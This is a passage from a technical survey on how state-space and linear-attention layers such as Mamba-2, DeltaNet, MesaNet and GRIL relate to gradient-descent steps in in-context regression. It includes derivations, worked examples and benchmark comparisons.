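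$$0.8\,(1,1) - 0.6\,(0,1) = (0.8,\ 0.2),$$

which favours the earlier task. In the experiments, models with such gates reached the optimum that scalar gates had missed.

Li and colleagues classify Mamba-2 as a model with scalar gates, which is correct for a single head. But a Mamba-2 layer has many heads, which have different decay factors and usually share keys and queries. Two heads that both store the label can serve as the two rows, and the output projection can subtract one from the other. A full layer should therefore have the flexibility of Theorem 6, apart from the effects of the gate and normalisation between the heads and the output projection.

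Input-dependent step sizes alone would not achieve this on the multitask prompts. Examples of both tasks have random inputs and the same extra coordinates, so nothing in them would lead a single head to take larger steps on the first task. If each example included a label for its task, one head could be enough.

### From existence to training

The duality implies that if some parameters make linear attention perform a gradient step, corresponding parameters make the core of Mamba-2 perform it too. The step is exactly the same in the limit of no decay; otherwise, the decay weights the examples. The complete block adds a convolution, an activation, a gate and a normalisation, and the construction has to ensure that these do not disrupt the gradient step. The normalisation is the hardest to handle because it removes the scale of the prediction unless other channels keep that scale fixed.

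The duality does not imply that training finds these parameters. It shows that two computations are equivalent for given queries, keys, values and decays, but training changes the parameters that produce them. The distillation results give reason for caution, because students with linear attention did far worse than those with Mamba-2, although both kinds of layer can represent the same matrices.

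Theorem 5 does not show where gradient descent ends up either, as it only identifies the lowest error within a restricted set of parameters. The experiments trained all the attention parameters without restrictions, but Li and colleagues trained each model ten times and reported the lowest test error. The results therefore show that training can find the solution, but not how often it does. Li, Lu and colleagues likewise criticize this line of work for leaving open whether practical training produces models that learn in context.

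There is a proof about training for a constant decay. Qin, Jiang and Zhu (2026), in *Learning to Adapt*, consider a task that drifts, with $w_i = \gamma w_{i-1}$ plus random noise, and a linear-attention layer with a fixed decay factor $\lambda$, as in RetNet. They show that gradient descent with infinitely small steps, from a particular kind of starting point, reaches a global minimum of the expected error. The trained layer predicts

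$$\hat y = c\,\sum_{i=1}^n \lambda^{\,n+1-i}\,y_i\,x_i^\top P\,x_q,$$

a weighted preconditioned gradient step. In experiments, random starting points led to the predicted behaviour too. The proof covers the other parameters but not the decay itself, which the researchers set by hand.

They also found that the best $\lambda$ for a drifting task is below 1, and the benefit can be calculated from the formula for correlated tasks. If the size of $w$ stays constant on average, two examples $k$ positions apart have correlation $\gamma^k$. For $\gamma = 0.95$, 10-dimensional inputs and 100 examples, equal weights reduce the error to only 92% of the error from always predicting zero. A constant decay of 0.9 reduces it to 66%. For long prompts, the optimal weights form a geometric sequence with a ratio of about 0.90, so input-dependent decays don't improve on a constant decay when the drift is this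 regular.

Decays computed from the tokens should have an advantage when relevance changes abruptly or some examples are bad. Li, Lu and colleagues prove a training result for bad examples, using a one-layer Mamba that learns to compute its decay this way. The model classifies inputs into two groups from a prompt in which some examples contain an added pattern and have random labels. After training on prompts with enough of these corrupted examples, it gives them little weight and can classify correctly even when they make up nearly all of the prompt, whereas linear attention can do so only when they make up less than half. The result requires the test patterns to be related to those in training, and it covers classification, not regression.

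*Trained Mamba Emulates Online Gradient Descent in In-Context Linear Regression* (2025) analyses training from random initial parameters. It relates the trained model's state updates to online gradient descent, which takes one step per example instead of one step on all of them.

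## Which loss the state update descends

The state of a Mamba-2 head at the end of a prompt equals one weighted gradient step taken at the query, as derived in the previous section. The head builds that state one token at a time, so each update can also be read as a small gradient step, but on a different loss. Mamba-2's updates don't depend on the error in the current prediction, whereas DeltaNet and several newer layers write that error into the state.

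### One step per token

In in-context regression with scalar labels, the state is a vector $h$ that predicts $h^\top x$ for an input $x$. If the key copies $x$ and the value copies $y$, each example changes the state by

$$h \leftarrow a\,h + b\,y\,x,$$

with decay factor $a$ and write strength $b$. Von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MesaNet*, derive this kind of update from the loss

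$$\ell(h) = -y\,h^\top x + \frac{1-a}{2b}\,\lVert h\rVert^2.$$

The first term is the negative product of the label and the prediction. It comes from Hopfield networks, a classical model of associative memory. The second is weight decay, a penalty on large weights also common in ordinary training. The gradient is $-yx + \frac{1-a}{b}h$, and a step of size $b$ against it gives $h + b\,yx - (1-a)h = a\,h + b\,yx$.

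The squared error $\tfrac12(y - h^\top x)^2$ has the gradient $xx^\top h - yx$. The extra term $xx^\top h$ is the input multiplied by the current prediction. A step of size $b$ now gives

$$h \leftarrow h + b\,(y - h^\top x)\,x,$$

which is the delta rule that Widrow and Hoff published in 1960. If the prediction is already right, the state does not change.

At $h = 0$ the extra term vanishes, so the two gradients agree. The batch reading can therefore use the squared error, because it evaluates every example's gradient at zero. In the per-token reading, $h$ is no longer zero once the head has written its first example, so that reading requires the inner-product loss.

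Test-Time Training layers fall between linear attention and the delta rule. As von Oswald and colleagues describe them, they apply the delta rule once per chunk of tokens. This is the ordinary delta rule if each chunk holds one token, and linear attention if one chunk covers the whole prompt and the state starts at zero.

### An example that repeats

Suppose the true weight is 2, the input is $x = 2$ and the label is $y = 4$. Let the rate be $b = 0.1$ and the decay $a = 0.9$, and let the state start at the true weight, $h = 2$. The delta rule computes an error of $4 - 2\cdot 2 = 0$ and leaves the state at 2. The decayed sum moves the state to $0.9\cdot 2 + 0.1\cdot 4\cdot 2 = 2.6$.

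If the same example repeats, the decayed sum rises to 3.14, then 3.63, and converges to 8, where each decay removes 0.8 and each write adds 0.8. The prediction is then 16, although the label is 4. The update still reduces its own loss, which here is $-8h + h^2/2$ and falls from $-14$ at $h = 2$ to $-32$ at $h = 8$.

The value 8 is $yx$. When the examples vary and $b = 1-a$, the state tracks a running average of $yx$ that weights recent examples more. For noiseless labels $y = w^\top x$ and inputs with mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$, the expected average is $\Sigma w$. This equals the weight vector $w$ for every choice of $w$ only if $\Sigma$ is the identity. Suppose two features each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5, and only the first affects the label, so $w = (1, 0)$. The expected average is then $(1, 0.5)$, which gives the irrelevant feature half as much weight as the relevant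 one.

Apart from a constant, the expected squared error is $-h^\top \Sigma w + \tfrac12 h^\top\Sigma h$. The expected loss for the decayed sum has the same first term, but the decay replaces the second with $\frac{1-a}{2b}\lVert h\rVert^2$. If $\Sigma$ is $\frac{1-a}{b}$ times the identity, the two losses agree, so the decayed sum descends the squared error on average. In the example this would require $a = 0.6$, and with that decay the state stays at 2.

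Even when the two updates agree on average, the decayed sum can keep moving. With $a = 0.9$ again and an input that alternates between 0.5 and 1.32, so that its mean square is 1, the decayed sum ends up swinging between 1.92 and 2.08, while the delta rule stays at 2.

A trained layer can partly compensate through its query projection. If all prompts share the covariance $\Sigma$, a preconditioner equal to $\Sigma^{-1}$ turns $\Sigma w$ back into $w$. In the repeated example, dividing the query by 4 gives the right prediction from the state 8. But a fixed matrix cannot correct for inputs that overlap by chance in one prompt. With 50 noiseless examples in 10 dimensions, the best single batch step still leaves the error of 0.18 from the previous section. A delta rule with rate $1/\lVert x\rVert^2$ removes all the error along each new input, which is on average a tenth of the squared error in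 $h$, so about $0.9^{50} \approx 0.005$ remains after 50 examples. Noisy labels would reduce this advantage, because that rate fits the latest label exactly, including its noise.

In *Learning in the Recurrent State*, Tian, Sushma and colleagues (2024) argue for the batch step instead. The result of per-token steps depends on the order of the examples, which carries no information in a standard regression prompt, and the gradient from one example is a noisy estimate of the gradient from all of them. Their proposed layer takes one batch step that weights all examples equally. Mamba-2's result does depend on order, because its decay favours later examples.

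### One step size for two jobs

$a$ and $b$ are independent in the example, but in Mamba the step size sets both, as Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *Longhorn*. With $a = e^{\Delta_t A}$ and $b = \Delta_t$, a Mamba-2 head needs $A \approx -1.05$ to get $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.1$. If a token then doubles the step, $b$ rises to 0.2 and $a$ falls to 0.81.

The weight decay term in the loss has strength $(1 - e^{\Delta_t A})/\Delta_t$. For $A = -1$, this is 0.95 at a step size of 0.1 and 0.43 at a step size of 2. With the zero-order hold from the Mamba paper, it is exactly $|A|$ at every step size. Training therefore sets the strength mostly through the constant $A$, while the token determines the step size. A larger projection for $B_t$ increases writing relative to forgetting, but it does so for all tokens alike. To clear the state without writing to it, a delimiter needs both a large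 step size and a key or value near zero.

Separate gates remove the restriction. *SpectralShift* (2026), a method for extending the context window of Gated DeltaNet, gives that layer's decay as

$$a_t = \exp\!\big(-e^{A_{\log}}\,\mathrm{softplus}(s_t + c)\big),$$

where $s_t$ is a projection of the token, and $A_{\log}$ and $c$ are constants. This is Mamba-2's decay in other notation. The write strength comes from a separate sigmoid gate, so a token can write strongly without erasing much. Separate gates do not require the delta rule. Some versions of gated linear attention have them too and keep the inner-product loss.

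### Regression as a common frame

*Test-time regression* (Wang, Shi and Fox, 2025) describes all these layers as regression on the key-value pairs in the prompt. Each layer fits a function that maps keys to values, then applies it to the query. The choices of weight for each pair, function class, and fitting algorithm define the layer.

With equal weights, linear functions and an exact fit, and with enough independent keys, the state would be

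$$S = \Big(\sum_i v_ik_i^\top\Big)\Big(\sum_i k_ik_i^\top\Big)^{-1}.$$

Replacing the second factor with the identity gives linear attention. If the weights decay with age, the same replacement gives Mamba-2. Wang and colleagues call the replacement crude because it ignores correlations between the coordinates of the keys. Softmax attention also fits this framework if its queries and keys have length one. It then estimates the value at the query as a weighted average of the stored values, with weights that depend on how close each key is to the query.

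One experiment compared several layers without learned parameters on a synthetic sequence. Each layer had to predict the next vector of a process with correlated noise. After a quarter of the sequence, the process became slower and more predictable. Linear attention did worst. Exact least squares with equal weights handled the correlations but kept a high error after the change, because it could not discount the old data. Softmax attention adapted quickly. Forgetting old data is thus a separate requirement from accounting for correlations, and a decay factor only helps with forgetting.

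In the table below, $S_{t-1}$ is the state before the token, $S$ is the variable in the loss, $\bar S$ is the state after decay, and $b$ is the write strength. The last column uses the earlier repeated example with rate 0.1 and, for layers with decay, $a = 0.9$.

| Layer | Loss | New state | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | $-v^\top Sk$ | $S_{t-1} + b\,vk^\top$ | grows without limit |
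| Mamba-2 | $-v^\top Sk + \frac{1-a}{2b}\lVert S\rVert^2$, with $b = \Delta_t$ | $aS_{t-1} + b\,vk^\top$ | 8 |
| DeltaNet | $\frac12\lVert v - Sk\rVert^2$ | $S_{t-1} + b\,(v - S_{t-1}k)k^\top$ | 2 |
| Longhorn, exact form | $\frac12\lVert S - S_{t-1}\rVert^2 + \frac b2\lVert v - Sk\rVert^2$, minimised | $S_{t-1} + \frac{b}{1+b\lVert k\rVert^2}(v - S_{t-1}k)k^\top$ | 2 |
| Gated DeltaNet | $\frac12\lVert v - Sk\rVert^2$, one step from $\bar S = aS_{t-1}$ | $\bar S + b\,(v - \bar Sk)k^\top$ | 1.74 |
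| Kimi Delta Attention | the same, with one decay per key coordinate | $\bar S + b\,(v - \bar Sk)k^\top$ | 1.74 |
| Gated DeltaNet-2 | none in general | $\bar S + (g^w\!\circ v - \bar S(g^e\!\circ k))k^\top$ | depends on the gates |
| MesaNet | $\frac12\sum_i\omega_i\lVert v_i - Sk_i\rVert^2$ plus a small penalty, minimised | $G_t(H_t+\Lambda)^{-1}$ | just below 2 |

### Layers that write the error

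DeltaNet applies the delta rule to vector-valued labels. If a prompt assigns the value 3 to a key of length one and later changes the value to 5, linear attention returns 8 for that key. With $b = 1$, DeltaNet removes the 3 before adding the 5, so it returns 5.

The delta rule can overshoot. In the repeated example, each step multiplies the error by $1 - 4b$, so the state diverges for any rate above 0.5. DeltaNet avoids this by scaling every key to length one. Longhorn, by Liu and colleagues, exactly minimises the sum of the squared error and the distance from the old state, instead of taking one gradient step. The resulting rate, $b/(1+b\lVert k\rVert^2)$, stays below $1/\lVert k\rVert^2$ however large $b$ is.

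Longhorn's code runs an approximation of this update. To allow a parallel scan, Liu and colleagues keep only the diagonal of the matrix $kk^\top$. The layer then has a separate decay for each coordinate, as Mamba-1 does, but it derives the decay from the key and needs no other forget gate. The approximation changes the loss. For example, if the key is $(1,1)$, the value is 2 and the state is $(1,1)$, the state already predicts the value correctly, and the exact update leaves it unchanged. The diagonal version moves the state towards $(2,2)$, which predicts 4, because it fits each coordinate to the whole value separately.

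At 1.3 billion parameters, Longhorn still reached the same average perplexity as Mamba with 1.8 times less data, although their final scores on eight language tasks were almost equal, at 52.35 and 52.25.

In *Gated Delta Networks*, Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024) add a decay to the delta rule and interpret it as weight decay. In the repeated example, it pulls the state below the true weight, to 1.74. Wang and colleagues show that, once the values are rescaled, the update is stochastic gradient descent on a squared error with a penalty on large weights. They suggest separating the penalty from the learning rate, as is common in ordinary training. This may matter less than it seems, since the layer already computes its decay and write strength separately.

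Yang and colleagues tested the two mechanisms on needle-in-a-haystack tasks, in which the model must retrieve the value from a key-value pair hidden in a long text. Each model had 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens. The table gives the percentage accuracy for texts of 4,000 tokens.

| Hidden value and surrounding text | Mamba-2 | DeltaNet | Gated DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
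| Pass key in repeated filler | 65.4 | 99.0 | 91.4 |
| Number in real essays | 56.2 | 18.6 | 92.2 |
| Long identifier in real essays | 4.6 | 22.4 | 27.6 |

DeltaNet retains the value when the rest of the text contains little to store. In real essays its memory fills up, and it retrieves numbers much less accurately than Mamba-2, even though its loss measures recall more directly. On six real-world retrieval tasks, Mamba-2 averaged 29.8, DeltaNet 26.2, Gated DeltaNet 30.6 and a transformer 37.0.

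### Solving the regression completely

MesaNet goes further than a gradient step and fits all pairs seen so far, with older ones weighted down. It keeps two running sums:

$$G_t = a_tG_{t-1} + b_t\,v_tk_t^\top, \qquad H_t = a_tH_{t-1} + b_t\,k_tk_t^\top.$$

$G_t$ is the decayed sum that a Mamba-2 head keeps, apart from the separate write gate. $H_t$ tracks the covariance, which Mamba-2 leaves out. The output is $G_t(H_t+\Lambda)^{-1}q_t$, where $\Lambda$ is a fixed diagonal matrix that keeps the inverse stable. In the repeated example, starting from zero, the first token gives $G = 0.8$ and $H = 0.4$. Ignoring the small effect of $\Lambda$, the ratio is already 2.

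Computing the inverse for every token would be slow, so von Oswald and colleagues use 30 steps of the conjugate gradient method, an iterative solver, to approximate the product of the inverse and the query. When they added a stopping rule, the solver reached the same quality in about 9 steps on average. The layer becomes gated linear attention if the solver takes no steps.

They compared the layers in the same one-billion-parameter model, trained on 50 billion tokens, and tuned the learning rate separately for each layer type. On tasks that require recalling facts from the context, MesaNet scored 41.8, DeltaNet 40.5, gated linear attention 39.6, Gated DeltaNet 39.5 and Mamba-2 37.7. The transformer scored 52.3. At 400 million parameters, gated linear attention scored 36.5, ahead of both delta-rule layers, so its inner-product loss is not an obvious handicap once the write strength has its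 own gate. Yang and colleagues, who used one learning rate for all models, had found the opposite ranking of DeltaNet and Mamba-2.

### The 2026 variants

Only some newer designs use squared error. Mamba-3 still adds products of keys and values without first subtracting the state's prediction from the value, as Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz (2026) note in *Gated DeltaNet-2*. Kimi Delta Attention keeps the delta rule and gives each key coordinate its own decay.

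Gated DeltaNet-2 splits the write strength into two gates. The erase gate $g^e$ has one entry per key coordinate and controls what the layer removes. The write gate $g^w$ has one entry per value channel and controls what the layer adds. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026), a comparison of such layers, explains how the older designs are special cases. If all entries of both gates equal the same number, the layer is Kimi Delta Attention, and if all decays are also equal, it is Gated DeltaNet.

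When the erase and write gates differ, the state can again drift away from a correct prediction. For example, with a key of length one, a value of 2, no decay, an erase gate of 0.25 and a write gate of 0.5, the state settles at 4 rather than 2.

In general, the update isn't a gradient step on any fixed loss. For one value channel, the derivative of the update with respect to the state is $-k\,(g^e\circ k)^\top$. The derivative of a gradient must be symmetric, and this matrix is symmetric only if the erase gate is equal at all nonzero coordinates of the key. Hatamizadeh and colleagues nevertheless report that the layer had the best overall results in a comparison with Mamba-2, Mamba-3, Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention, at 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens. The performance of these layers therefore does not seem to depend on descending a loss exactly.

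### Whether Mamba-2's update deserves the name

Von Oswald and colleagues call both kinds of update gradient descent, each on its own loss. The algebra and the batch reading both support that name. If the inputs have identity covariance, up to a scale that matches the decay, the per-token updates also follow the gradient of the squared error on average.

The case against starts from how little the inner-product loss rules out. Any write $u$ that does not depend on the state is a gradient step on the linear loss $-h^\top u$. Saying that Mamba-2 descends such a loss therefore says nothing about what it writes. Yang and colleagues and Hatamizadeh and colleagues list an objective for every layer they compare, but a similar problem affects those lists. For any change $U$ to a state $\bar S$, the new state minimises

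$$\lVert S - \bar S\rVert^2 - 2\langle S, U\rangle,$$

where $\langle S, U\rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching entries. Even Gated DeltaNet-2 has an objective of this form.

People usually expect a learner that descends a loss to correct its mistakes, but a single Mamba-2 head cannot compare its prediction with the label. Only a stack of layers could do so, by working on residuals. For one layer, "gradient descent" seems a fair name for the batch step on squared error, but it is misleading for the per-token updates unless the loss is also named. This matters for reading the work by Jiang and colleagues on trained Mamba models, which has "online gradient descent" in its title. One way to tell the delta rule from the decayed sum is to repeat an example that the state already predicts correctly, which leaves the state unchanged under the delta rule but generally changes it under the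 decayed sum.

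## What trained models compute on regression prompts

A Mamba-2 head can implement a gradient step with suitable parameters, but training may produce a head that computes something else. Three groups trained recurrent layers on in-context regression and compared the results with a gradient step. Each found a close match, but none of the layers was a complete, unmodified Mamba layer.

### A recurrent network that learns linear attention

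The earliest study is Zucchet, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Gated recurrent neural networks discover attention*. They used a simple recurrent layer with two entry-by-entry products, one before the state and one after it:

$$h_t = \lambda\circ h_{t-1} + (W_1u_t)\circ(W_2u_t), \qquad o_t = D\,\big[(W_3h_t)\circ(W_4h_t)\big].$$

Here $u_t$ is the token. Training sets the matrices and the decays $\lambda$, with one decay for each coordinate (or neuron) of the state. Unlike in Mamba, the decays do not depend on the token.

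This layer can reproduce linear attention exactly. Neurons with $\lambda = 1$ add up the products of keys and values, and neurons with $\lambda = 0$ hold only the current query. The output product multiplies the two, and $D$ sums the results. For example, suppose the one-dimensional pairs are $(1,2)$ and $(3,6)$, with each pair in one token, and the query is 2. The $\lambda = 1$ neuron reaches $2\cdot1 + 6\cdot3 = 20$, the $\lambda = 0$ neuron holds 2, and their product is 40. Multiplying by a learning rate of 0.1 gives the right answer, 4.

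For tokens with $p$ numbers, the construction needs $p^2$ memory neurons and $p$ query neurons. The matrices in the output product then have about $p^2$ rows and columns, so the parameter count grows as $p^4$, compared with $3p^2$ for linear attention. For this reason, Zucchet and colleagues call their results partly negative.

In the first experiment, a layer with 100 neurons was trained to imitate a linear-attention layer with random weights and four-dimensional tokens. After training, 86 neurons could be removed without changing the output. The remaining 14 match a compact version of the construction, which stores a symmetric key-value matrix in 10 neurons and the query in 4. All 14 had a decay of 0 or 1. A linear map recovered the attention layer's queries and key-value products almost perfectly from these neurons.

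### Comparing the network with a gradient step

For regression, Zucchet and colleagues used prompts of 12 examples, with three-dimensional inputs and labels. Each token contained both $x_i$ and $y_i$, as in the construction for linear attention. The layer had 80 neurons and started from random parameters.

The trained model's loss was 0.0945, compared with 0.0947 for one gradient step with the best learning rate. Always predicting zero would give 0.5. Different methods can have the same loss, so the paper also compares the functions themselves.

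Many different settings of the weights give this layer the same function, which makes a direct comparison of weights uninformative. But the layer uses only sums and products, so its response to a single token is a polynomial in the token's entries. A gradient step writes $yx^\top$ and, with the same token as the query, returns $\eta\,y\,(x^\top x)$. The first output should therefore be

$$\eta\,(x_1^2y_1 + x_2^2y_1 + x_3^2y_1),$$

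where the subscripts number the entries of $x$ and $y$. The best learning rate for this task is $1/14.8$, or 0.0676. The trained layer's three coefficients were 0.0681, 0.0682 and 0.0682, and all its other coefficients together had a norm of 0.006. This comparison does not test how the layer combines several tokens, but the matching loss suggests that it adds them up as a gradient step would.

Training also produced a compact version of the gradient-descent step. Regression needs only the nine products of labels and inputs and the three entries of the query, so 12 neurons are enough. When Zucchet and colleagues varied the layer's size, the loss reached the gradient-descent level at around the size their low-rank construction requires.

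The result did not hold for every task or network. On associative recall, where the model must return the label stored with a given input, the same kind of layer learned a different method. It used one neuron per label to store a number for the matching input, then selected the stored number closest to the query's. On regression, nonlinear recurrent networks with enough parameters did better than one gradient step. The GRU, an older design that cannot implement linear attention, did best.

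Zucchet and colleagues argue that one Mamba layer can emulate linear attention. Their argument is theoretical and uses a simplified layer without the convolution. They did not train Mamba.

### A Mamba-1 layer with its decay fixed

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied the same question for Mamba-1 in *Trained Mamba Emulates Online Gradient Descent in In-Context Linear Regression*. They prove what solution training reaches from random initial parameters. Their prompts contain $n$ noiseless examples with standard normal inputs in $d$ dimensions, and each token again holds both $x_i$ and $y_i$.

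The model is the selective SSM alone, without the convolution and the gate of a full Mamba block. Several further assumptions simplify it:

- Every entry of $A$ is $-1$, so all state coordinates decay at the same rate. In this respect the layer is a Mamba-2 head.
- The step size is $(\ln 2)/n$ at every token. It does not depend on the input, and training does not change it.
- Training changes only the projections that compute $B$ and $C$, with their biases.
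- The state has at least on the order of $d^2$ coordinates, and the prompt at least on the order of $d$ examples.

Under these conditions, gradient descent converges with high probability to a layer that predicts

$$\hat y = c\sum_{i=1}^n a^{\,n+1-i}\,y_i\,x_i^\top x_q, \qquad a = 2^{-1/n},$$

where $c$ is a constant that depends on $n$ and $d$. This is the decayed sum from the earlier sections, and the same form that Qin and colleagues derived for a layer with constant decay.

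The proof tracks the dot products between columns of the two projection matrices, because the prediction depends on the matrices only through these products. Training drives these products to a multiple of the identity matrix, so the layer compares $x_i$ and $x_q$ by their plain dot product. Training also removes the label's influence on the key, which would otherwise add unwanted terms in $y_i^2$. However, training could stall at a point where the layer ignores some input dimensions. Jiang and colleagues show that a large state with random initial values avoids this. In their experiments with $d = 4$ and 30 examples, states of only 8 or 20 coordinates reached the predicted loss.

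They bound the loss, half the mean squared error, by $3d(d+1)/(2n)$. Always predicting zero gives a loss of $d/2$, so the bound is informative only for prompts with more than $3(d+1)$ examples. The true loss is about a third of the bound or less. For $d = 4$ and $n = 50$, the bound is 0.6, and the formula for $\hat y$ gives a loss of 0.188.

### How much the fixed decay matters

With a step size of $(\ln 2)/n$, the total decay over the prompt is exactly one half, whatever its length. The first example has a weight of $c/2$ and the last slightly less than $c$. For $d = 4$ and $n = 50$, the weights rise from 0.0126 to 0.0249, while the best equal weight would be 0.0182.

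Such a mild decay costs little. For weights $\omega_i$ with the best common scale, the loss is

$$\frac{d(d+1)}{2\,(m+d+1)}, \qquad m = \frac{\big(\sum_i\omega_i\big)^2}{\sum_i\omega_i^2},$$

where $m$ is the effective number of examples. Equal weights give $m = n$. A total decay of one half gives about $0.96\,n$, so the layer loses as much accuracy as if it had discarded 4% of the examples. The formula reproduces the losses that Jiang and colleagues list for $d = 10$. With 10 examples their Mamba layer has a loss of 2.667 and the best linear attention 2.619, and with 70 examples the losses are 0.702 and 0.679.

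If the decay were strong enough to reduce the first example to a thousandth of its initial weight, $m$ would be only about $0.29\,n$. The choice of step size also produces the $1/n$ rate in the bound. If the decay stayed constant as prompts got longer, $m$ would level off at $(1+a)/(1-a)$, which is 144 for the decay that belongs to 50 examples. The scale $c$ also fits only one prompt length, so a layer trained on prompts of 50 examples and then given 100 would overestimate $w$ by 36% on average.

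Jiang and colleagues justify their input-independent step size by arguing that the symmetry of the data should make any dependence on the token vanish during training. When they tested this by training the relevant weights from a random start, the norm of the weights fell from 0.89 to 0.18 in 80 epochs and had almost stopped falling by then, so the dependence weakened but did not clearly disappear. They did not train the constant part of the step size, which sets the decay. Training it would probably push the decay factor towards 1, because equal weighting is best for this task.

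### The contrast with transformers

Jiang and colleagues conclude that Mamba and transformers learn in context by different mechanisms. In their account, a transformer takes one gradient step on all the examples, weighting them nearly equally, while Mamba takes an online step at each token. They attribute the difference to the transformer's global attention and Mamba's sequential state updates.

Their theorem gives this contrast little support. Both predictions are weighted sums of the same terms $y_i\,x_i^\top x_q$, and both equal one gradient step from zero on a weighted squared error. Only the weights differ, by less than a factor of two, and the researchers chose the decay that produces this difference. The transformer in the comparison is a linear-attention layer without softmax, which can also run as a recurrence, so sequential processing does not distinguish the two models.

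The phrase "online gradient descent" comes from writing the update as

$$\tilde h_i = \tilde h_{i-1} + (1-a)(\beta\,y_ix_i - \tilde h_{i-1}),$$

where $\tilde h$ is the projected state and $\beta = c/(1-a)$. The bracket looks like an error, but it does not compare a prediction with a label. This is the decayed-sum update from the previous section in another form.

*A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning* (Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz, 2026) gives better evidence for a difference in the weights themselves. It considers predictors that must answer after every example, not just at the end of the prompt, and measures each one's total excess error over the best possible predictor. A single layer of linear attention, or of an SSM with fixed decays, can at best weight an example by its distance from the current position. The best such weights are equal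 within a window for attention and decay exponentially with distance for the SSM.

The SSM has the lower total error under this measure. Equal weights small enough for a long window make the first predictions much too small, whereas exponential weights emphasise the latest examples and adapt faster. If all input directions are alike, attention's excess error is about 15% higher than the SSM's. Arda and colleagues report that experiments with trained transformers and Mamba-2 models confirm which kind of weighting each family tends to use. The two families may well use different weights when the error at every position counts, but these are still weightings of the same sum.

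Jiang and colleagues also argue that selection is essential, because S4 combines its inputs with fixed coefficients and cannot adapt to a new $w$. This holds for a single S4 layer, which never multiplies a label by an input. However, their Mamba layer needs selection in $B$ (the key) and $C$ (the query), while its decay is fixed, as in S4.

### Inputs and labels in separate tokens

In both studies, each token contained an input and its label. Tian and colleagues put inputs and labels in separate tokens in the work that proposed the batch-step layer from the previous section, which they call GRIL (Gradient-based Recurrent In-context Learner). Their prompts have the form $x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2, \dots$, with the query input at the end.

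To write an example and answer the next query in one recurrent step, the layer needs $x_t$, $y_t$ and $x_{t+1}$ together. GRIL therefore reads a window of three tokens and moves it forward by two. It computes keys $k_j$ and values $v_i$ for the tokens in the window and writes a weighted sum of all their products:

$$Z_t = Z_{t-1} + \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\,v_ik_j^\top, \qquad o_t = \beta\,Z_t\,q_t.$$

Here $C$ is a learned $3\times3$ table, not the $C_t$ of an SSM, and $\beta$ is now a readout scale. In the gradient-descent construction, keys, values and queries are copies of the tokens. $C$ has one nonzero entry, which pairs the second token as value with the first as key and so writes $y_tx_t^\top$. The query $q_t$ is the third token, $x_{t+1}$.

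The earlier pairs and the query 2 form the sequence 1, 2, 3, 6, 2. The first window, $(1,2,3)$, adds $2\cdot1 = 2$ to the state. The second, $(3,6,2)$, adds $6\cdot3 = 18$, so the state is 20. With $\beta = 0.1$ and the query 2, the output is 4. If the window moved one token at a time, it would also cover $(2,3,6)$ and add $3\cdot2 = 6$, the product of one example's label and the next example's input, which would raise the output to 5.2.

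Mamba's short convolution also gives the layer access to neighbouring tokens, but it blends them into one vector before the layer forms any product, and it slides one token at a time. To write only $y_tx_t^\top$, the convolution would have to select one position for the key and another for the value. The layer would also need a step size near zero at every input token, which requires some way to distinguish inputs from labels.

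A recurrent layer that moves one token at a time needs a window of only two tokens to pair each input with its label, because the query can arrive at a later step. GRIL needs a third token only because it writes and answers in the same step.

GRIL needs on the order of $f^2$ parameters for inputs and labels with $f$ dimensions, while the construction of Zucchet and colleagues needs on the order of $f^4$. To take several gradient steps, a stack of layers keeps a second sum, $\sum_i x_ix_i^\top$, which supplies the part of the gradient that depends on the current estimate of $w$.

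### What training found in GRIL

Tian and colleagues trained single GRIL layers from random parameters on prompts of 10 examples. Their loss was 0.206, compared with 0.207 for one exact gradient step. The layer's input, recurrent and readout weights also aligned with the construction, as did its sensitivity to changes in the query.

They then removed parts of the layer. Removing either the window or the multiplication of the state by the query raised the loss to 0.414, which they describe as an approximate doubling. This is slightly worse than the 0.411 that always predicting zero gave in a separate comparison on the same task, so the reduced layers had learned nothing useful about the examples.

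Changing the window's width also spoiled the match:

| Window width | Loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.835 |
| 2 | 0.668 |
| 3 | 0.206 |
| 4 | 0.836 |
| 5 | 0.836 |

Windows of four or five tokens include everything in the three-token window, so a layer with a wider window could represent the same step. Tian and colleagues therefore attribute these two failures to optimisation. All four failed runs did worse than predicting zero, which also suggests that they had not trained properly.

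The close match holds only for a single layer. Models with two, three and four layers reached losses of 0.141, 0.111 and 0.092, compared with 0.156, 0.132 and 0.118 for plain gradient descent with the same number of steps. The deeper models had learned something better than the steps in the construction. Von Oswald and colleagues saw the same with deeper linear attention.

### Existing layers on the same task

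The GRIL experiments include a rare test of Mamba's standard block on regression prompts. With one to four layers and no extra linear projection, Mamba's losses ranged from 0.413 to 0.539, which is no better than predicting zero.

This probably reflects the training setup more than a limit of Mamba. Tian and colleagues report a single learning rate for these models, and adding a linear projection to a four-layer Mamba improved its results. Park and colleagues, whose *Can Mamba Learn How to Learn?* (2024) they cite, had already trained Mamba to do in-context regression and found SSMs comparable to transformers on such tasks. However, a good score on these tasks does not show which method the model uses to solve them.

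DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet, for which they tried four learning rates, did much better. A single layer of either reached losses of 0.152 to 0.158, well below the loss of one gradient step. A convolution of width 2 was enough, which is consistent with the argument that the third token is not essential. With four layers, the losses fell to between 0.030 and 0.040.

One pass of online gradient descent on the squared error, with a tuned learning rate, gave a loss of 0.160 on the same task. The single delta-rule layers came close to this loss, as one would expect if they apply their built-in rule to the examples. But only the losses are known to agree, because Tian and colleagues did not compare the predictions or parameters. In their interpretation, a loss below 0.207 rules out a single gradient step, and only GRIL recovered that step.

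### GRIL on text

To see whether the layer works outside regression, Tian and colleagues trained language models on WikiText-103 with about the same number of parameters and the same training budget.

| Model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet-2 | 15.10 |
| Mamba-2 | 15.77 |
| GRIL with input-dependent decay | 16.77 |
| TTT-Linear | 17.51 |
| GRIL, base version | 17.62 |

TTT-Linear is one of the Test-Time Training layers from the previous section. The better GRIL version computes its decay from the newest token and rescales and normalises the layer's output. The gradient-descent analysis assumes a fixed decay, so it does not cover this version.

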